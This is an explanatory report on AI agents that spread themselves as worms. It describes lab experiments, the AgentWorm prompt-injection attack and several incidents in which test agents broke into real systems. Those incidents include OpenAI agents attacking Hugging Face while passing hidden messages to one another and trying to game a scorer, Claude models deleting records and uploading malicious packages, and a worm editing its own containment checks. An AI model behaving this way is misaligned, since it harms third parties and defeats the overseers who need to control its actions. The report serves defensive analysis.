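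Curl comes closer to having nearly every flaw removed, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there after earlier tools had searched. But curl is small compared with a browser or an operating system, and most software gets much less attention. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's data, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. A website with a neglected plugin would still be at risk even if nearly every flaw were removed from Firefox.

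New code can introduce vulnerabilities as defenders fix old ones. In Ozment and Schechter's study, 38% of the flaws came from code added after the first version. AI lets developers write code faster, but it can also check that code before release, so its effect on the number of vulnerabilities depends on which use grows more. New kinds of software are already adding flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck found 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products, including tools for building agents and automating work, though this doesn't establish whether AI wrote the faulty code.

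Releasing fixes can also put people who don't update at greater risk. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect users who install the new version, but attackers can study the changes for clues about how to attack those who keep an old one. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but many routers and industrial devices don't update themselves. Even if developers stopped introducing new flaws, an agent could still use the old ones for as long as those machines stayed online.

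## What happened when researchers built AI agents that spread themselves?

An exploit gets an agent into a machine, but the agent has spread only once a working copy runs there and can attack other machines. For a language model, this means moving a harness and often many gigabytes of trained parameters (the model's weights), then getting them to run on unfamiliar hardware. Researchers studied this copying step on its own before combining it with breaking in.

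### Copying without breaking in

In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models a harness and told them to replicate. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, across ten trials, Meta's Llama model made a separate, working copy of itself 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen model 90% of the time. The models explored the machine to work out how they were running, made a plan, and changed it when files were missing or software conflicted. Sometimes they shut down other programs or restarted the machine to fix a problem. In one scenario, the researchers told the model to instruct its copy to make further copies, a cycle that could continue indefinitely.

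Ten trials are too few to compare the two models with much confidence. Guan and colleagues point out that replication tests of this kind, including the Fudan group's 2025 follow-up, do not measure whether an agent can spread by breaking into a variety of machines.

AISI's RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and staying there for long periods. AISI found that the leading models of the time could use services that rent out computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. It concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

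The models were therefore best at what an agent needs to rent servers and weaker at what a worm needs. AISI also cautioned that a model that can do each task separately might not complete the whole sequence.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, reported the experiment that comes closest to an adaptive WannaCry. They ran their worm on an open-weight model released in 2025, without retraining it. The model fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, the specialised processor that language models usually need.

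Models this small had done poorly in earlier security tests. They retried failed exploits, lost track of passwords they had found, and wrote code with syntax errors. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models could make good enough decisions but lacked technical knowledge, which a harness could supply. Their harness splits an attack into stages and gives the model only the information and tools for the current stage. In separate calls, the model proposes a plan, checks it against what has already failed, carries out one action, summarises the result and judges whether the attack is making progress. After several failures in a row, the harness makes the model try a different vulnerability. Copies of the worm also share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same host at the same time.

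People therefore designed much of the worm's adaptability in advance. They decided when the agent should give up on an approach, but not what it should try instead.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. They planted at least one vulnerability in each host but gave the agent no information about the hosts or their flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each and did not intervene. The agent sometimes edited its own code after a failure, so the researchers inspected each host directly instead of relying on the worm's logs.

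| Stage reached | Average number of hosts per run | Share of all 33 hosts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Agent gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| A new copy of the worm was running | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm exploited 70% of the network's 33 hosts. Guan and colleagues give the figure as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of hosts whose vulnerability the agent had identified. Their figure for hosts running a copy of the worm, 61.8%, is a share of all 33.

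The worm's copies also infected other machines. The longest chain of infections in a run averaged 5.1 generations, counting the first machine's direct victims as the first generation, and the longest in any run was seven.

### Many failures, many attempts

Single attempts were much less reliable than the totals for a week suggest. The agent identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts, and Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for exploitation. The counts for individual hosts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, so the 44% apparently excludes attempts in which the agent had not identified the vulnerability. The worm made up for this by trying again, averaging about three attempts per success.

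Two thirds of the exploitation failures came from errors in execution. The agent had chosen a suitable technique, but its code had a syntax error, it gave a tool the wrong settings, or it failed to connect one step of the attack to the next. In another quarter of the failures, the agent had identified the type of flaw but could not find its exact location on the host.

A worm with a tested exploit would avoid most of these mistakes. The agent had many more ways to break in than WannaCry, but it was often bad at using them. On a host with the Windows flaw that WannaCry used, it took control in only eight of 30 attempts. On a host with the flaw behind the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, it succeeded once in 54 attempts.

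The worm copied itself more reliably, installing itself on 88% of the hosts it exploited, but only after the researchers had written dedicated installation tools. When the model had to write the installation commands itself, it kept making errors. With the tools, it mainly had to handle the cases they couldn't, such as a missing software library or a refused permission. Self-installation was one of the abilities that RepliBench had found weak a year earlier, and the better tools handled much of what might otherwise have required a better model.

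### How far the worm adapted

The variety of ways into the hosts is the best evidence that the worm adapted. According to the researchers' inventory, a published software vulnerability was the intended way into only ten of the 33 hosts. Most of the others had weak, reused or default passwords, services that anyone could use without logging in, or flaws in custom-built applications. For at least two hosts, the researchers supplied an initial login. Even with every available patch installed, most of the imaginary company's machines would still have been open.

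Once the agent had identified the problem, it gained full control about as often for these general weaknesses (55%) as for published vulnerabilities (52%), averaged across hosts. General weaknesses are harder to prepare for because the details differ between machines and there is no public exploit to start from. The agent's results were similar with or without access to Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits.

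Three hosts had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts. On two of the hosts, its 28 successes are less impressive because they relied on Linux flaws that only help someone who already has an account on the machine, and a document in the worm's knowledge base contained public instructions for exploiting them. The third host had a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool for data analysis, that lets an outsider in without a password. The agent succeeded there in 13 of 27 attempts.

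An agent that follows published instructions still needs new ones. If a worm got them from ordinary security websites, cutting it off from those sites would be harder than cutting Conficker off from its update addresses, because defenders need the sites too.

The worm adapted by turning published vulnerabilities into exploits and switching between kinds of attack route. It found no unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and finding them is the ability that has received most of the attention in discussions of Mythos Preview and Astra. It had to find flaws in the custom applications without a public description of them, but the researchers had planted those flaws, which were of well-known types.

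### An easy network

Every host on the test network was vulnerable, so s in the epidemic model was 100%. The researchers installed no antivirus or other active defences, and nobody removed the worm from infected machines. Every host could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. The experiment therefore measured how an agent attacks vulnerable machines but could not show whether the reproduction number would be above 1 on a real network.

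The worm made 222 of its 996 attempts on the four hardest of the 33 hosts and succeeded only ten times. On a well-protected network, where most hosts were like these four or had no usable flaw at all, it would probably spend nearly all its time on failed attacks. Each failure would also give defenders another chance to notice the worm, which the researchers had deliberately given no means of hiding.

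Guan and colleagues also did not test what matters most for the objection from adaptation, which is whether the worm would find a second way into a host after someone had closed the first. The worm could enter different hosts by different routes, but nobody patched anything during a run, and the inventory lists only one intended way into each host. A direct test would be to patch the most common route halfway through a run and see whether infections recovered. The hosts would need to share some flaws and have several each, as machines on real networks often do.

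The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, Code Red doubled its infections in about 23 minutes. In an average week-long run, each generation in the longest chain of copies took a little under a day and a half, so defenders who cleaned machines within a day of infection could have removed many copies before they spread further.

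Infections also grew linearly at first, not exponentially as the epidemic model predicts. One likely reason is that the worm's computing power stayed fixed as it spread. Guan and colleagues ran all 15 experiments at once on a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which could handle roughly ten requests at a time for each run. Capturing a host that nominally had a GPU did not add to the pool. In a real outbreak, each captured GPU could speed up the worm, although the worm might start more slowly than it did in these runs if the attacker had only one GPU.

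A self-sufficient worm would have to both spread and run its own model, but the researchers tested these abilities separately. In the main runs, each copy's requests passed back through its parents to the first machine, which forwarded them to the shared pool. Disconnecting that machine would have left the copies without a model. In a separate test, the worm tried to install its own model on hosts with real GPUs. It succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts, but the researchers had given it administrator passwords for those hosts. The experiment's design gave five of the 33 hosts a GPU, probably a far higher proportion than in an ordinary office. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough to run this model, but a worm would still have to reach them.

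In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, the worm spread much faster because they had accidentally packaged it with a file containing administrator passwords for the test network. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its copies. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which used the same passwords, which still worked, to quickly spread through the network again. The passwords helped the worm more than any of its exploits did, which illustrates why hubs matter so much.

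### Which model gets copied?

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had published a related experiment in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent finds and exploits a flaw in a web application and obtains login details from the host. It then installs a model there, along with a copy of its harness and instructions. The researchers tested four types of flaw. A successful copy could then attack a new target without help from the original agent.

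| Model carrying out the attack | Successful attempts | Did it copy its own weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Yes |

An agent that uses one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models has no weights of its own to copy, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed a Qwen model instead. After Opus 4.6 infects a host, that host runs Qwen, so the next infection depends on how well Qwen can attack.

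A copy that succeeds 33% of the time has to make at least four attempts on similarly vulnerable hosts to have a reproduction number above one, meaning that it produces more than one further copy on average. At a 6% success rate, it would need at least 17. The Toronto worm made repeated attempts, whereas Palisade's figures are for single attempts.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a commentator named Casanova-Mazet as saying that success rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months on Anthropic's frontier models. The figures match the study's results for two different models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The increase is evidence that newer Claude models are much better at breaking into a vulnerable server and installing software on it. Neither model had access to its own weights, so the increase does not mean that Claude has become 13 times as likely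 to copy itself.

The Qwen results matter more for a worm that has to carry its own model. The 27-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.4 and ran on a single GPU. It also outperformed an older Qwen model more than four times its size, so a worm might gain more from a newer small model than from an older large one.

Palisade's agents both broke into machines and copied a whole model onto them, two steps that the Toronto group tested separately. But Palisade's agents attacked a much narrower range of targets, and the researchers had planted the flaws. A security specialist points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new host would also be easy to notice. A worm could send less if only a few of its copies carried a model, as in the Toronto design, but then the other copies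 would depend on those few.

### Spreading without data-centre hardware

The Toronto and Palisade agents both relied on data-centre GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether a worm that carries a model's weights from device to device could run on cheap household devices instead. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the five steps such a worm must complete: find a target, gain the ability to run code on it, transfer the weights, start the model, and repeat the process from the new device. Anthropic tested several of these steps, but not all with the same model or on the same devices.

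In the first test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had to start a model on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. The hardware included Macs, servers, small Nvidia computers and several kinds of AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Volný reports that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation of the model passed its notes to the next.

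An agent that can work out how to install itself on an unfamiliar device is less limited by what its author prepared than the Morris worm, which could not adapt its VAX-only exploit to Sun machines. If the agent also passes on notes, later copies may be better at spreading than earlier ones without anyone updating them. However, adapting to a new device is different from finding a new way in, and this test did not require the model to break into the hardware.

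The second test used 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Gemma 4 26B, a 26-billion-parameter model, was too large for any one box, so the researchers divided it among all 15. Together they generated 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a model takes about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target, so a worm this slow could spend weeks on a single host if it worked the same way.

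Only the third test involved spreading across a network. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices, each with an open maintenance port that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, spread its software to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating itself across consumer hardware. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the researchers acknowledging that they kept the break-in trivial, which makes their result an upper bound on success in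 the real world.

The smallest model that can complete the process is too large for the devices to run. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The tests leave out most of the difficulty of breaking in, so small models that reach that level could still fail to spread among devices whose owners have closed the maintenance port.

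Such devices are not hard to find. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the conventional botnet Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. According to Volný, Anthropic estimates that a network of this size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 high-end Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each copy would have at most roughly 1/3,300 of one GPU's power.

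Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. A worm that doubled every three days would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million. At Code Red's early rate, it would take about eight hours. The slower worm would give defenders far more time to respond, provided someone noticed that a television box was infected. Much of the danger would come from the worm having no central server to shut down, an advantage that Conficker C already had in part.

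In all these tests, people told the agents to replicate. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were instead told to convert a shared program into another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The experiment is relevant to how a worm might begin without a malicious author, but it adds little evidence about how far one could spread.

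### Worms that infect AI agents

The term "AI worm" also covers self-copying messages that infect AI agents, where the language model is the victim rather than the attacker. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a message on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active agents. The agents can run commands on their owners' machines and talk to one another in shared channels.

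The attack gets an agent to save the worm's instructions in a file it reads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent carries out those instructions and passes them to other agents it interacts with. The attack doesn't need a software exploit in the usual sense, because the agent already has the permissions it needs to follow them. The weakness is that the model treats text from strangers much like instructions from its owner.

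Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five language models, three ways of delivering the attack and three harmful tasks. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Its success rate was highest, at 82%, when it arrived as an add-on from the platform's public marketplace. It could pass through up to five agents in succession, and it worked on a second platform after the researchers adapted it.

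AgentWorm is more like a fixed-exploit worm than like the Toronto worm. Its three delivery methods were all chosen before release, and an infected agent repeats whichever one it received. Models can alter the message as they pass it on, but the researchers found that chains of infection died out mainly because these changes accumulated until the message no longer worked.

A single countermeasure can also block all three delivery methods. OpenClaw's existing sandbox setting, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely in the tests. But in the public configurations the researchers examined, almost nobody had turned on the controls that would have worked.

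## Have adaptive agents or AI-driven worms spread outside the laboratory?

In the laboratory, the Toronto and Palisade agents worked out at run time how to enter a machine and left behind working copies that could attack others. None of the cases below, which occurred outside the laboratory and came to light by September 2026, clearly combined adaptation with self-copying. They include AI agents that adapted but were not confirmed to have copied themselves, and worms that spread without adapting.

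Breaking into machines does not by itself count as self-copying here, because an agent could control a thousand machines from its original host without leaving a working copy of itself on any of them.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it had trained to be highly persistent on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

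Many of the agents had an impossible task. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves. Agents that could not find the intended exploit looked for ways to cheat. One of the few things they could reach was an internal server that supplied software packages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had discovered how to leave messages for one another in folder names on the package server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in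 the attack. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to other AI agents, so they expect some errors in their account.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the aim was to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already generate correct answers. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

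The agents' activity fell partly because they were trying to deceive the scorer and found nothing at Hugging Face that would help. A conventional worm, by contrast, keeps spreading from every machine it enters, whether or not the machine holds anything useful.

### What happened when OpenAI closed a route

The Toronto researchers did not test whether their worm would find a second way in after someone had closed the first. OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough version of that test on its package server.

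| Date in 2026 | What the agents used | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | A flaw that gave them internet access through the server | A team noticed some of the activity |
| 26 June | An unknown flaw that gave them administrator access | Replaced the server on 5–6 July, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed a shared credential |
| 8–9 July | Another unknown flaw, which restored their internet access | Did not yet detect it |
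| 13 July | A further unknown flaw, which let them run code on the server | Did not yet detect it |
| 19 July | A published Linux flaw, for which they adapted a public exploit | Stopped the tests on 20 July and later removed the server from the environment |

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about two days. Closing the known routes had delayed them only briefly, which supports the objection from adaptation. But adaptation may not be the only reason they got back so quickly. All the flaws in the table except the last were in one product, which may have been unusually weak. The internal model had also trained during a period when agents could reach the internet through the server, so it may have learned to look there.

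The agents also kept changing their approach at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its files. About 11 hours later another agent got a server to run its commands. Hugging Face had rejected some connections because they came from OpenAI's network, so agents also worked from a testing application they had broken into on the cloud service Modal.

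The agents began by running commands on a single worker, a program that processes datasets, and gained administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models or datasets. The company also verified that its published software packages were clean. Altered packages could have carried the attack to its users.

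The agents in this episode showed all three route-adding abilities on the ladder of adaptation. They found unknown vulnerabilities, adapted an exploit for a published one, and used exposed credentials when those were easier. They also found an unknown flaw, wrote an exploit and used it on someone else's live machine in sequence, while the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra had measured these steps separately. But hundreds of cooperating agents did this, many of them running for days on OpenAI's computers, so the episode doesn't show that one copy of a worm could do the same with the computing power of a captured machine.

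### Spread without confirmed self-copying

The agents gained control of more and more of Hugging Face's machines, but their models kept running at OpenAI. The small script they installed on the workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. It depended on the agents to choose its next target or devise an exploit. In this respect the agents were more like the operators of a botnet than like a worm.

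Two phrases in public accounts suggest something closer to self-copying, but neither establishes that a model or a harness had moved to Hugging Face. Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel referring to "a self-respawning fleet" on the company's machines.

The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July, but participation in the attack spread from agent to agent. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. This partly resembles AgentWorm, in which messages change what other agents do, although the messages here did not contain instructions to copy themselves.

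Less is known about what happened on OpenAI's own systems. The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it missed those of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Patel argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents copied their own weights, though he doubted that they had.

OpenAI does describe access that outlasted the agents that first gained it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key, and code for using it, that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used these to create new administrator credentials, so they did not need to keep any program hidden on the server. The Toronto researchers had a similar problem when passwords that still worked helped one surviving copy of their worm retake the network. In both cases, stopping the running agents was not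 enough, because the information they had gathered could still be used to get in.

Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all 11 main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped abruptly at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process terminated them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents detected that their credentials no longer worked, and one posted this on the message board.

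An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents probing the company's research network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It then stopped the ExploitGym tests and, over the following days, shut down the internal model. It could shut the model down only because the model ran on its own computers. Even so, nobody is known to have deliberately stopped the agents while they were inside Hugging Face.

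### Other test incidents

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests built by an outside company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single agent that worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In the incident most like a worm, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model needed an email address to register. It tried to get money for a phone number so it could open an email account, and when that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

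Mythos 5 had therefore changed its approach after a failure and got its code onto machines it had not singled out in advance. As far as Anthropic describes the incident, Mythos 5 did not give the package a way to spread from those 15 systems. In the terms of the epidemic model, one source produced 15 infections, which led to no others.

The other incidents had less to do with spread. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

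These cases are better evidence of how an intrusion might begin without a malicious operator. Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The internal model had stopped its attack, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the original transcript, so the decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

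In its own tests, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access, or about one run in 12. This is evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions when they can reach real systems, but it doesn't show that they broke into those systems or copied themselves.

### Shai-Hulud: self-copying without a reasoning agent

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, automated the step missing from Mythos 5's package. It spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer or an automated build system installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for access tokens. If it found one that allowed publishing on npm, it inserted itself into the developer's other packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages in the first outbreak, and further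 versions followed in November 2025 and in 2026.

The worm's author had chosen this route in advance. Like the Morris worm, Shai-Hulud used whatever credentials it found, but always in the same way. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that the author had used a language model to write part of the original version, partly because the code contained emojis and unusually full comments. Any such help came before release, and once running, the original worm looked for credentials with an ordinary scanning tool.

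Adding a model to Shai-Hulud's search for credentials would be a small step. QUIETVAULT already used AI tools for a similar search, though not to spread. A worm that searched with a model would probably find more credentials than Shai-Hulud did, but it would not be an adaptive agent if it could do only one thing with them.

Shai-Hulud also shows that a worm can get around patching without reasoning. It relied on developers' legitimate permission to publish, so there was no single software flaw to fix. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that matched the malware, while developers had to replace their stolen credentials. Those measures worked because every new infection had to pass through npm, which an agent could avoid if it were able to switch to another way of spreading.

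### What criminals and states do with AI

Known attackers mostly use AI for more ordinary work. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after the first break-in. This is called lateral movement, and it is the activity closest to what a worm does.

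The share of banned accounts that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers also used AI more for finding user accounts inside networks they had already entered, and less for phishing. Anthropic studied only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail, so these shares may not be typical even of its own bans.

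In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, with people intervening only at a few key points. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that attackers of every kind it investigated have since adopted this way of working. The company chose the most notable cases for that report, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

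In one case, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for reuse. PROMPTFLUX's developers had been experimenting with a similar idea, but this group used it in live operations against government and defence targets. However, the agents rebuilt the malware on the group's side, and the changes, like the disguises of earlier viruses, could prolong infections but not give the malware new ways to spread.

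Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also obtained more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of this work. The attack reached many victims quickly without self-copying, because one supplier already had access to all of them.

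In another intrusion, an attacker stole a victim's key to a commercial AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. This suggests that an agent could also get around the size of capable models by stealing access to one as it spread, instead of carrying one. Its copies would still depend on the provider, which could cancel each stolen key, but an agent could spread a good deal in three weeks.

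In the operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic can see only what its own users do. It would have no record of an attacker who ran an open-weight model on private hardware, or of a worm that ran one on machines it had infected. Attackers who want to avoid a ban have a reason to work in these ways, so the cases Anthropic can observe may be less autonomous than the ones it cannot.

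### What the missing combination can show

The table sorts the main cases by the two properties, with the Toronto worm for comparison.

| Case | Did it find new ways in after release? | Did it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, which asked a model for routine commands | No | Not reported |
| Shai-Hulud | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Not confirmed |
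| The Toronto worm, in the laboratory | Yes | Yes |

The table lists no real outbreak in the last row's category. How strongly this suggests that none has happened depends on the kind of outbreak. If an AI-driven worm had spread as fast as Code Red by September 2026, it would almost certainly have been noticed, even if nobody had yet worked out that a language model was involved.

A slow or small outbreak could escape notice. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, it had identified the intruder as an autonomous agent but did not know which model the agent used. Anthropic missed a January 2026 incident when it first searched its own transcripts, and found it only in August. OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed records of what their models had done, but the victims of a worm that ran its own model might have only the traces left on their machines. They might treat each infection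 as a separate break-in by a person.

The period is also too short to say much about how often such worms will appear. Guan and colleagues reported their worm in June 2026. If attackers had been releasing similar worms at random since then, at an average of one a year, there would still be about a 72% chance of seeing none in the first four months.

The lack of an outbreak also does not show that defences would have stopped one. Attackers may have been able to build an adaptive worm but seen no reason to. The ShinyHunters affiliates could steal from hundreds of organisations without one, and a program that spread by itself might have drawn attention to them before they were paid.

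## What could stop an adaptive agent if one patch cannot?

Defenders can limit how many machines an agent attacks from each host even if they cannot list the routes it might use. In the epidemic model, R = a × s, where a is the number of machines that each infected machine attacks and s is the share of machines open to attack. Patching a flaw lowers s by closing one route. Lowering a works against every route, including those nobody knows about.

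| Defence | What it changes | Term it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into segments | How many machines an infected one can reach | a |
| Fresh authorisation for each access | Whether a stolen password or a place on the network is enough to get in | s |
| Memory-safe code | Whether a common type of flaw can occur | s |
| Detecting behaviour | How soon defenders notice an infection | a |
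| Isolating infected machines | How long an infected machine can attack others | a |
| Revoking passwords and keys | How long stolen credentials keep working | s |

The ten-route agent in the earlier example had an a of 20 and an s of 18.3%, so its R was 3.7. Isolating infected machines in a third of the time would lower R to 1.2, and halving s would lower it to 1.8. Neither would stop the outbreak alone, but their effects multiply, so together they would bring R down to 0.6.

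Network segments, access checks and memory-safe code are in place before an attack begins. Detection, isolation and revocation happen during the attack, so their value depends on how fast the agent spreads.

### Barriers already in place

Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can contact those in another only through a controlled point, such as a firewall. Suppose an infected office computer infects an average of 0.6 other office computers and 0.5 servers, and an infected server infects an average of 0.6 other servers and 0.5 office computers. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but R for the two together is 1.1. If a firewall between the groups cuts both 0.5 averages to 0.1, R falls to 0.7.

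*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes a similar calculation for malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. In its example, which uses assumed rather than measured inputs, isolating agents and controlling what they store lowers R from 1.092 to 0.381.

Dividing a network into segments may slow an agent less than it slows a worm like Code Red. Code Red picked addresses at random, so a firewall that blocked half of those addresses stopped half its attempts. An agent can find out which machines it can reach and attack only those. If it has time to attack five machines before someone cleans its host, confining it to a segment of 200 barely lowers *a*. The outbreak still can't grow beyond those 200 machines while the firewall holds. Lowering *a* substantially takes much smaller segments. Guan and colleagues recommend this approach,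 called micro-segmentation, but did not test it.

The way Guan and colleagues contained their own experiment is better evidence that a barrier can hold. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm rewrote a built-in list of addresses it was not supposed to contact and deleted a check that was making its copies crash. Guan and colleagues assumed the worm could break any control on a machine it had captured, so they put the real barriers in software outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not edit them. The worm never spread beyond the laboratory, though a more capable model might have found a flaw in the barriers.

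OpenAI's package server shows how such a barrier can fail. Both groups wanted their agents to be able to install software without reaching the internet. In Toronto, a proxy supplied stored copies of packages, and separate rules stopped the proxy from connecting to the outside. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package server and then, according to Matsuoka, moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. A service that two segments share needs its own barrier, because an agent that takes it over can get around the firewall.

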